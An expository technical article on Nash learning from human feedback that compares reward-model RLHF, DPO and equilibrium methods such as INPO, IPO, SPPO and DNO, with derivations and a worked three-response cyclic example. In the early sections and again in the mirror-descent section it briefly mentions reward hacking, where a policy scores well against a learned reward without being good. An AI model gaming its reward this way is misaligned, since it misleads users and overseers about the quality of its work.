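# Learning a Nash Equilibrium Policy Directly from Preference Comparisons, Without a Reward Model

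## Preferences as a two-player game

Nash learning from human feedback is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on comparisons, which are judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. The more common approach turns the comparisons into a numerical score for each response and then trains the model to score highly. Nash learning instead uses the comparisons directly, as the payoff of a game between two language models that each try to produce the response a judge prefers. It trains towards the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy. No other model can beat an equilibrium model more than half the time.

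Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good example answers. A *policy* here is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the model that preference training starts from, and training penalises the policy for moving away from it.

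### Comparison data and the reward-model pipeline

A comparison dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the response an annotator preferred, and the response the annotator rejected. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to use being busy as an excuse and adds that professors have to deal with it. People find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write down what makes an answer good. The label records which response the annotator preferred, but not how strongly.

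The usual route from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

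This assumption is stronger than it may look. It rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and B beats C 70% of the time (7 to 3), then A must beat C about 95% of the time (21 to 1).

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages after supervised fine-tuning. In the first, developers fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a single response and outputs a score. Training minimises

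−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. The loss falls as the network scores winners further above losers. In the second stage the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy π to maximise

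average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β (beta) sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates the annotators' preferences, and a policy optimized hard enough against it can produce responses that score well without being good. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, the penalty limits this "reward hacking" only to some extent.

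The second-stage objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing that constant requires a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible for a language model, so the second stage needs reinforcement learning.

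Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets round the problem by reading the solution backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. Putting the difference into the first-stage loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

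−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Developers can minimise the DPO loss on a fixed dataset, without a separate reward network or sampling from the policy during training. DPO still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption, because each response has a score, β times a log ratio, and the predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model. DPO is not exactly equivalent to the two-stage pipeline, however. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example in which some minimisers of the DPO loss give probability to a response that nobody compared and that the reference policy never produces.

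### The preference function and its game

Nash learning works directly with the *preference function* P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that the comparison oracle prefers y to y′ for the prompt x. The *comparison oracle* is whatever answers comparisons during training, whether a person, a language-model judge or a trained model. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) assume only that the order of presentation makes no difference, so that P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). The probability is therefore 50% when a response is compared with itself. The preferences need not be transitive.

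The function extends from responses to policies. Draw a prompt, draw one response from each policy, and put the pair to the oracle. The probability that the response from π wins is the *win rate* of π against π′, written P(π ≻ π′). Now let two players each choose a policy, with the win rate as payoff. The payoffs always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum, and both players have the same options, which makes it symmetric. This is the *original game*. Its solution is the policy with the best worst case:

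π* = the policy π that maximises min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses a classical argument to show that this worst-case win rate is one half. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can secure whatever the opponent does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, when players may randomise, the lowest win rate the opponent can hold the player to is also v. But the opponent has the same options, so the highest win rate it can secure is v, and the lowest it can hold the player to is 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2 and P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π.

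Randomising requires no change to a language model, which is already a distribution over responses. The theorem also needs the set of policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) assume this in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Convexity holds for unrestricted distributions over responses, but only approximately for networks of a fixed size.

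The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any opponent gets against the policy, minus the lowest win rate the policy gets against any opponent. In a symmetric game these two rates sum to 1, so if the best opponent wins 60% of the time, the policy's lowest win rate is 40% and the gap is 0.2. A policy with a gap of g wins at least 1/2 − g/2 of the time against any opponent, and a policy with a gap of zero is an equilibrium policy.

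### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The oracle prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A population of people who each hold a strict ranking can produce a cycle like this, but its three percentages can add up to at most 200. These invented percentages add up to 220, so they describe a slightly erratic oracle. They could come from a language-model judge that sometimes contradicts itself.

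A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so it has to rank the three responses in one order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate free score for each response, the fitted model ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the comparison data. This is because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its average in the data, and a higher score always predicts a higher average. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 65% of its comparisons, C wins 45% and B wins 40%, so the model ranks A first.

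The fitted scores are about 0 for A, −0.55 for C and −0.69 for B. They imply that A beats C 63% of the time and C beats B 53% of the time, but the true rates are 40% and 30%. So the best possible fit predicts the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. A policy that maximises this reward always answers A, and with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy it still answers A 99.5% of the time. An opponent that always answers C beats the always-A policy 60% of the time, so the always-A policy has a duality gap of 0.2.

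The ranking also depends on which responses the annotators saw. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever a Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the fitted scores change with the distribution from which the responses were drawn. In this example, if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, C ranks above A when B makes up less than a seventh of the sample. Some developers replace the percentages with the majority verdict before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks responses by how many pairwise comparisons they win. Each response here wins one, so the reward model would score all three equally.

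The equilibrium policy has to break even against each response, or an opponent could exploit it. Against an opponent that always answers A, the policy loses by 80 points (90 to 10) when it answers B and wins by 20 points (60 to 40) when it answers C, so it needs four times as much C as B. Against an opponent that always answers B, it wins by 80 points with A and loses by 40 with C, so it needs twice as much C as A. The shares of A, B and C are therefore 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. C has the largest share even though its average win rate is below one half, because it is the only response that beats A.

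*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises an objection to this target, that the equilibrium is a worst-case solution against an adversarial opponent and so more pessimistic than reward maximisation. In the example, always answering A wins 60% of the time against an opponent that picks one of the three responses at random, while the equilibrium policy wins exactly 50%. A developer who cares about beating a typical alternative therefore has a reason to prefer A. The case for the equilibrium depends on caring about the alternative that does best against the policy, or on thinking it wrong to give every user A when most judgements favour C over it. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) goes further and defines an aligned policy this way, as one that no other policy dominates under the preference relation, with no hidden utility for it to maximise.

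### The regularised game

Most methods for language models do not play the original game. They add the same KL penalty that the reward-model pipeline uses, once for each player. In this *regularised game* the first player maximises, and the second minimises,

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy: a learned preference model is most accurate on responses like those from the reference policy, and developers may want to stay close to a model they already know to be safe.

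The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique, which is not guaranteed in the original game. If two responses tie at exactly 50%, for example, every mixture of them is an equilibrium of the original game. Halpern and colleagues note that the original game has multiple equilibria only when there are degenerate ties like this one. The regularised game always has exactly one equilibrium, which Munos and colleagues prove by comparing two candidates. The preference terms cancel, leaving −β times a sum of KL divergences between the candidates. If both are equilibria, that sum must be zero, which is possible only if they are the same policy. With the two tied responses, the regularised equilibrium is the reference policy, because neither response has a win rate that would justify moving away from it.

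At the regularised equilibrium each player is already giving the best reply to the other. The best reply has the same form as the solution to the reward problem, with the win rate against the opponent in the place of the reward:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x) / β).

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be solved for. For the three responses, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the solution gives probabilities of about 0.43 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.42 for C. Against that mixture, A wins 51.7% of the time, B 41.0% and C 51.4%, and putting these win rates back into the equation gives the same probabilities. A larger β moves the solution towards the reference policy, and a smaller β moves it towards an equilibrium of the original game.

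| Policy | Shares of A, B, C | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Duality gap, original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 40% | 57% | 53% | 0.20 |
| Reward maximiser | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 90% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Equilibrium, original game | 0.29, 0.14, 0.57 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Equilibrium, regularised game (β = 0.1) | 0.43, 0.15, 0.42 | 48% | 59% | 49% | 0.035 |

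Reward maximisation does no better than choosing at random, as measured by the duality gap. Response A beats the random policy 60% of the time, and response C beats the reward maximiser equally often.

The last row shows a difference that matters for reading any guarantee in this field. Each game has its own duality gap. In the regularised game, Zhang and colleagues compute it from J, penalties included, and by that measure the policy in the last row has a gap of zero. In the original game the same policy loses slightly more than half the time to A and to C. What carries over is a weaker promise. Since J(π*, π) is at least one half for every π, rearranging the terms gives

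P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − β · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)].

The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent that stays at least as close to the reference policy as it does. Against an opponent that moves further away, its win rate can fall below half by at most β times the extra distance, measured as KL divergence. An opponent that always answers A has a KL divergence of about 1.10 from the uniform reference policy, while the regularised equilibrium has one of about 0.09. The equilibrium policy is therefore guaranteed to win at least 40% of the time against this opponent, and it actually wins 48%.

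### Origins in voting theory and dueling bandits

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, call the solution a *maximal lottery*. It is a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. If one candidate beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the lottery always picks that candidate. Germain Kreweras proposed the solution in 1965 to settle elections in which majorities form a cycle, and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in the 1980s.

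Machine learning researchers reached the same object through *dueling bandits*, which Yue and colleagues formalised in 2009. A learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best. The standard application was web search, where an engine can mix two rankings of results on one page and observe which ranking's links the user clicks. Most early work assumed that some action beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues dropped this assumption and looked for a randomised policy that beats or ties every policy, which they called a *von Neumann winner*. Such a policy always exists, and it doesn't change when someone adds identical copies of an action, while the action with the best average win rate can.

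Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, applied the idea to the theory of learning from human feedback over sequences of actions. They make two copies of the environment, let one player act in each, and use the comparison between the two resulting sequences as the payoff. Finding a von Neumann winner then means finding an equilibrium in a known class of games. When the preference depends only on where each sequence ends, two ordinary learning algorithms playing against each other will find that equilibrium.

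Soon afterwards, in a 2023 preprint, Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models, named the approach Nash learning from human feedback, and added the KL penalty. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has a guarantee for the final policy in the regularised game. Swamy and colleagues, who use the name *minimax winner*, showed that the second player is unnecessary. Because the game is symmetric, two copies of the same algorithm that start from the same point would make the same moves, so a single policy can train against itself. This avoids holding two large models in memory and balancing one against the other. They experimented on simulated continuous control, not language. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) includes a small language-model test of the cyclic case. With a population whose preferences among three colours form a cycle, a method based on maximal lotteries converged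 to a model that names each colour about a third of the time.

### What "without a reward model" can mean

Papers in this area use the phrase for different things, and the differences decide what a developer has to build.

In the weakest sense of "without a reward model", a method fits no scalar scores but still learns a model of preferences. Munos and colleagues first train a *pairwise preference model*, a network that takes both responses and predicts which one an annotator would prefer. Zeng and colleagues describe this pipeline as having two stages, fitting the preference model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then searching for the equilibrium of the game it defines. This removes the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the learned model may still be wrong. In principle, an ideal pairwise model does not shift with the sampling as Bradley-Terry scores do, because the probability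 that people prefer one given response to another is the same however the two responses entered the dataset. Munos and colleagues concede that a real model trained on limited data may still shift.

A stricter use also excludes the learned pairwise model, and the training algorithm queries the oracle directly. For Swamy and colleagues, the oracle can be a person, a prompted language model or a trained preference model. Their algorithm samples several responses, has the oracle compare them, and rewards each response with the share of its comparisons that it wins. The algorithm recomputes this share against the current policy, so no network has to predict it. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate the share at all, because their loss needs only pairs of responses from the current policy and the oracle's preference within each pair. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*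 (2026) also avoids fitting a preference model, and cautions that most existing analyses assume the preference game is known exactly and study only how fast an algorithm finds the equilibrium.

The strictest use allows no oracle beyond a fixed dataset. DPO meets this condition, and people often describe it as free of a reward model, but Swamy and colleagues class it as reward-based because its loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method by Azar and colleagues, also works from a fixed dataset and optimises the preference probability directly. But Munos and colleagues observe that it optimises against a fixed opponent, and the best reply to a fixed opponent is generally not an equilibrium. In the three-response game, for example, the best reply to the uniform reference policy is to answer A every time.

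## Turning an equilibrium step into a loss on compared pairs

The regularised equilibrium appears on both sides of its own equation, so training has to approach it in steps. The simplest method repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best reply to it. Zhang and colleagues warn that this greedy scheme is unstable, and in the three-response game it never settles. With β = 0.1 and a uniform start, the share of A goes from 33% to 69%, then to 46%, 26%, 35% and 73%, moving above and below the equilibrium share of 43%.

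### The mirror descent step

Mirror descent takes a more cautious step. Let π_t be the policy at round t, and leave the prompt out of the notation, since the same argument applies to each prompt separately. Write P(y ≻ π_t) for the win rate of a response y against π_t. Moving a little probability onto y changes the player's payoff at the rate

P(y ≻ π_t) − β log(π_t(y) / π_ref(y)),

up to a constant. This is the win rate of y, minus a penalty that grows as the policy raises y above its reference probability. The new policy maximises the average of this quantity, minus (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t). The KL term keeps it near the current policy, and a larger step size η lets it move further. The solution is

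π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ).

The first factor gives more weight to responses that do well against the current policy. The other two form a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and the current policy. According to Zhang and colleagues, staying near the current policy keeps the updates stable, and staying near the reference policy guards against reward hacking. If ηβ = 1, the current policy drops out of the product and the step is the greedy best reply. If β = 0, the reference policy drops out and the step is the Hedge, or multiplicative weights, update for the original game.

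As in the reward-model pipeline, the constant that makes these probabilities add up to one is infeasible to compute, and the way round it is the one DPO uses. Dividing the new probability of y by that of another response y′ cancels the constant. Taking logarithms and moving the known terms to one side suggests the definition

h_t(π; y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − ηβ log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] − (1 − ηβ) log[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)],

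and the new policy satisfies, for every pair of responses,

h_t(π_{t+1}; y, y′) = η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)].

A developer can compute h_t for any pair of responses, because a response's log-probability under a language model is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The right-hand side is harder to compute because it contains the two responses' win rates against everything the current policy might produce, and a single comparison shows only which of two responses won.

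If the win rates were known, training could minimise the *win-rate loss*, the average over pairs y, y′ from π_t of

( h_t(π; y, y′) − η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)] )².

Among policies with the same possible responses, only the new policy has zero loss, because zero loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses and the probabilities must add up to one. The methods below differ mainly in how they supply the missing difference in win rates.

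### Why a winner and a loser are enough

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, draws two responses independently from the current policy, asks the oracle which is better, and minimises the average of

( h_t(π; y_w, y_l) − η/2 )²,

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The target is the same constant for every pair, however narrow or decisive the preference. It is not obvious that this should work, because the target for a particular pair is generally wrong even on average. The loss nevertheless has the same minimiser as the win-rate loss, as the following version of the proof by Zhang and colleagues shows.

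Let f(y) = log π(y) − ηβ log π_ref(y) − (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y), so that h_t(π; y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′). Let p(y) = P(y ≻ π_t). The average of p(y) over responses y drawn from π_t is 1/2, because a policy wins against itself half the time.

Expanding the square in each loss gives the average of h_t², a cross term, and a term that does not depend on π and so cannot affect the minimiser. The average of h_t² is the same in both losses, since swapping the two responses changes only the sign of h_t. Only the cross terms remain to be compared.

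In the win-rate loss, the cross term is −2η times the average of (f(y) − f(y′)) · (p(y) − p(y′)). The two responses are independent draws from the same policy, so this average equals 2 · avg[f(y) p(y)] − 2 · avg[f(y)] · avg[p(y)]. Substituting avg[p(y)] = 1/2 turns it into avg[(2p(y) − 1) f(y)]. The cross term is therefore

−2η · avg[(2p(y) − 1) f(y)].

In the label loss, the cross term is −η times the average of h_t(π; y_w, y_l). For a given pair, averaging h_t over which response wins gives (2P(y ≻ y′) − 1) · (f(y) − f(y′)). Averaging over y′ with y fixed turns P(y ≻ y′) into p(y), so the part containing f(y) contributes avg[(2p(y) − 1) f(y)]. By symmetry, the part containing f(y′) contributes the same amount. The cross term is therefore −2η avg[(2p(y) − 1) f(y)], as before. The two losses differ only by a constant, so they have the same minimiser.

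The first step of the three-response example illustrates the regression, with η = 1 and a uniform starting policy that is also the reference. The value of β therefore doesn't affect this step, and h_t is just the log-ratio of the two new probabilities. The loss pulls the log-ratio of A over B towards +0.5 in the 90% of comparisons where the oracle prefers A, and towards −0.5 in the other 10%, so the average target is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A.

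No policy can match all three averages, because log-ratios around a loop must add up to zero and these add up to 0.7. When all pairs are equally common, minimizing the squared loss spreads the discrepancy evenly, so each fitted log-ratio is 0.233 below its target. The fitted log-ratios are 0.167 for A over B, −0.033 for B over C and −0.133 for C over A. They equal the differences between the win rates against the uniform policy, which are 60% for A, 43.3% for B and 46.7% for C. The new policy is about (0.367, 0.311, 0.322).

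So a single step discards the cyclic part of the preferences. The cycle reappears in the next round, when the oracle compares responses from the new policy. A is now more common, and C beats A, so C's win rate rises to 47.5%.

The proof fails if the responses in a pair are not independent draws from the current policy. Suppose that four in five of the informative pairs compare A with B, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairings. The fit then stays closer to the A–B average, and the log-ratio of A over B is 0.36, more than twice the correct 0.167. Selecting pairs for clear contrast can cause this kind of error.

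Zhang and colleagues do choose pairs that way in their experiments. They draw eight responses per prompt and compare them in four pairs. The winners then play each other, as do the losers, until one overall winner and one overall loser remain. The researchers compare these two once more and add the pair to the training set only if the overall winner wins again. The whole procedure takes eleven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and it gives a clear contrast. But the proof does not cover the resulting data, so in practice INPO's step only approximates mirror descent.

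Their step size is also large, with η = 200 and ηβ = 1/3 in the notation used here. If one response's win rate is one percentage point higher than another's, its odds relative to the other should then grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in a single round. The method runs for three rounds, each with new prompts, and a trained model, rather than people, labels the responses.

### IPO on a fixed dataset

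The label trick is older than INPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced it with identity preference optimisation (IPO). The responses in its dataset come from some fixed policy μ, and the aim is to maximise

P(π ≻ μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ) / β), and the loss on each labelled pair is

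( log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )².

This is the INPO loss with ηβ = 1, except that the pairs come from μ. The proof above still holds with μ in place of π_t, provided that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's does not meet this condition.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a weakness in DPO. If y beats y′ in every comparison in the data, the Bradley-Terry model can only fit this with an infinite difference in score. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the probability of y′ goes to zero, whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty stops working. This can happen even when the underlying preference is moderate. If annotators prefer y 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour y in just over half of cases. A separately trained reward model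 usually underfits such data, which protects the final policy, but DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

In IPO, the same three labels give a target log-ratio shift of exactly 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a finite factor of about 148, and a larger β reduces it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which develops a variant of an IPO-based method, explains that the difference arises because DPO maximises an implicit reward that has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL term, whereas IPO maximises a preference probability, which cannot exceed one.

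The opponent in the IPO objective is μ throughout training, so the solution is the best reply to μ in the regularised game. IPO therefore finds the equilibrium only if the equilibrium policy is the best reply to μ as well as to itself. With two possible responses, this condition holds for every μ, because the difference between their win rates is the same against any opponent. With more responses, the condition usually fails, although it always holds when μ is the equilibrium policy. More comparisons from μ only give a more accurate estimate of the same best reply.

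In the three-response game with β = 0.1 and data from the uniform policy, IPO assigns probabilities of about 0.69 to A, 0.13 to B and 0.18 to C. An opponent that always answers C beats this policy 54% of the time. The policy's duality gap in the original game is 0.086, compared with 0.035 for the regularised equilibrium at the same β. With the same preferences and reference policy, but data from a policy that answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, IPO assigns 0.57 to C and 0.42 to A.

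*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) bases its analysis on this explicit solution because the solution separates the effect of the sampling policy from that of the reference policy. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), the two policies are the same. That paper treats the reference policy as the opponent and writes IPO as the ordinary RLHF objective, with the win rate against the reference policy as the reward. IPO can be rewritten this way for any fixed opponent, because each response then has a single average win rate that can serve as its reward. A scalar reward is insufficient only when the opponent changes with the policy.

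### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, let the opponent change. Their method, *Online IPO*, keeps the IPO loss but draws both responses from the current policy. When computing the gradient, it treats those responses as fixed data and ignores how changing the policy would change what it samples.

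The loss stops pushing on the policy only when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / β),

which is the equation for the regularised equilibrium. Replacing the source of the pairs has turned a best-reply method into an equilibrium method. Calandriello and colleagues also show that the expected gradient points in the same direction as *self-play*, in which a policy climbs its own payoff against a frozen copy of itself. An individual online IPO update uses both responses, raising one and lowering the other. Plain self-play by policy gradient updates only the response it sampled as the player. The two agree on average, but using both responses can reduce the noise.

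If we expand the square, drop the constant and multiply by β, the loss becomes −h + βh², where h is the winner–loser log-ratio relative to the reference policy. The first term raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the same strength for every pair. The second pulls the log-ratio back towards its reference value, more strongly the further it has moved.

Online IPO and INPO share an equilibrium but approach it differently. INPO holds π_t fixed for a round, collects a dataset and minimises the loss on it before sampling again. Online IPO samples new pairs as it takes gradient steps, so it never finishes minimising against one opponent. If it did, each round would produce the greedy best reply, which cycles in the three-response game. Zhang and colleagues object that it is unclear how effectively a gradient method minimises the objective, and they present INPO as a sequence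 of problems that each have a known solution.

The squared loss matters here, because DPO does not reach the same policy even when its pairs are sampled from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO never share a stationary point unless the preference is an exact tie. Suppose that y beats y′ 80% of the time, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. Online DPO's stationary point gives y a probability of 80%, the same as reward maximisation under the Bradley-Terry model. The regularised equilibrium gives y only 57%, because the win rates of y and y′ against any given policy differ by 0.3.

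Calandriello and colleagues use a trained pairwise preference model in their experiments instead of raw labels. The model estimates the probability that the first response wins, and the training loss averages over the two possible labels, weighted by their estimated probabilities. This removes the randomness of a single label and leaves the expected loss unchanged if the preference model is correct. The method still depends on a learned model of preferences, although it has no scalar reward model.

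*IPO-MD* changes the source of the pairs again, borrowing an idea from Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues. Both responses come from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − m) · π_ref(y)^m,

where m is between 0 and 1. Setting m = 0 gives online IPO. Setting m = 1 gives training against the reference policy alone. In between, the oracle compares responses closer to those of the reference policy, where a learned preference model is more likely to be reliable.

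The mixture also changes the solution. When IPO-MD converges, the trained policy is the best reply to π_mix rather than to itself. Raising the best-reply equation to the power 1 − m and multiplying by π_ref^m shows that π_mix satisfies the equilibrium equation of a game with the stronger penalty β/(1 − m). With m = 0.25, one of the two values that Calandriello and colleagues try, that penalty is a third larger than β. The trained policy therefore differs slightly from the equilibrium under either penalty.

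Sampling exactly from π_mix is infeasible because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses. Calandriello and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token log-probabilities and normalise at every token. This is easy to run but defines a different distribution, because in the exact mixture a token's probability also depends on how much the two models agree on everything that may follow it. Zhang and colleagues cite the difficulty of sampling from π_mix as a practical reason to sample from the current policy alone.

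### Estimating the win rate of each response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, estimate the win rates that the label methods avoid. Their method, SPPO, works on the original game, so β is zero and the step becomes

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

Here Z_t is the normalising constant, equal to the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from π_t. SPPO does not cancel it by comparing two responses. It fits the change in each response's log-probability separately, minimising the average over y from π_t of

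( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2] )²,

where P̂ is an estimated win rate and the 1/2 comes from replacing log Z_t with η/2. A response that wins more than half the time should gain probability. One that wins less than half the time should lose it, and one that ties should stay where it is.

To compute P̂, Wu and colleagues sample five responses per prompt and compare them using PairRM, a pairwise preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Each response's estimate is its average probability of beating the five, counting 50% against itself, so a response certain to beat the other four gets 0.9, not 1. They train only on the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, each with its own estimated win rate. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Five responses need only ten comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues count this growth among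 the drawbacks that INPO avoids.

SPPO's extra comparisons allow some freedom in choosing the training data. Each response has its own target, so with exact win rates and the exact constant, the solution would be the same however the training responses were selected, as long as every possible response had some chance of being included. In INPO, the constant η/2 is correct only when averaged over independent pairs, so keeping just the extreme responses changes the solution. SPPO's advantage is weaker when win rates are estimated, because choosing the highest of five noisy scores favours a response that happened to meet weak opponents, and its estimated win rate tends to be too high.

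Wu and colleagues also prefer to fit responses separately because a pairwise loss controls only the gap between winner and loser. Suppose there are two samples, the oracle prefers one with probability 1, and η = 4. The estimated win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, so SPPO's targets are a rise of 1 in the winner's log-probability and a fall of 1 in the loser's. The pairwise label loss, with β = 0, has only a target gap of 2 between these changes. That target is also met if the winner's log-probability falls by 1 and the loser's falls by 3, which shifts probability to responses outside the pair.

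This objection applies when data is limited. When the pairs cover every response, the requirement that probabilities add up to one rules out such solutions, and the pairwise loss has a unique minimiser. But one pair per prompt covers almost none of the possible responses, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that DPO can lower the loser's probability while barely changing the winner's.

Fitting each response separately requires approximating log Z_t. Wu and colleagues use η/2, which they derive by assuming a very large sample in which a coin flip decides the winner of every pair, so all win rates approach one half. If the responses instead form a strict ranking and the better one always wins, log Z_t is log((e^η − 1)/η). This is 0.54 when η = 1, close to the approximation of 0.5, but about 993 when η = 1,000, the value in their experiments, which is almost twice the approximation of 500.

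η/2 is the lowest value that log Z_t can take, because the win rates average 1/2 and the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. Unless every response ties, the SPPO targets therefore describe probabilities that add up to more than one. In the three-response game with η = 1, log Z_1 is 0.503, so using 0.5 instead makes a negligible error. With η = 1,000, the target would multiply the probability of A by e¹⁰⁰, although it starts at one third and can at most triple. In a language model, any one long response starts with a tiny probability that can grow by a much larger factor, but the targets together still add up to more than one.

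Wu and colleagues argue that the constant need not be exact. The squared loss resembles a policy-gradient method in which the win rate is the reward and the constant is a *baseline*, a number subtracted from all rewards to reduce noise. They acknowledge that the replacement reduces noise only when it is close to the true value, and suggest tuning it. The argument also fits how they train. Each round carries forward a model trained for a single pass over about 20,000 prompts, which presumably ends well before the network reaches targets in the hundreds. If so, the learning rate and the stopping point limit the step at least as much as η does.

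### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from the same step for the original game but return to pairs, which cancels Z_t exactly. Write u(y) for log[π(y)/π_t(y)]. The new policy must satisfy u(y) − u(y′) = η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)]. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) fits this relation with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting a probability, instead of a squared one. For each pair it defines

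- a target weight z = σ( P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) ),
- a prediction ẑ = σ( [u(y) − u(y′)] / η ),

and minimises −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ). The loss is smallest when ẑ = z. Since σ is strictly increasing, that happens exactly when the log-ratio equals η times the difference in win rates.

The loss has the same form as a Bradley-Terry likelihood but does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. The weight z is a transformed difference between the average win rates of y and y′, not the probability that y beats y′, and these averages exist for any preference function. Because the target is correct for each pair separately, the responses may come from any two policies, including a stronger model. Their source affects how much data an accurate fit needs but does not change the target policy.

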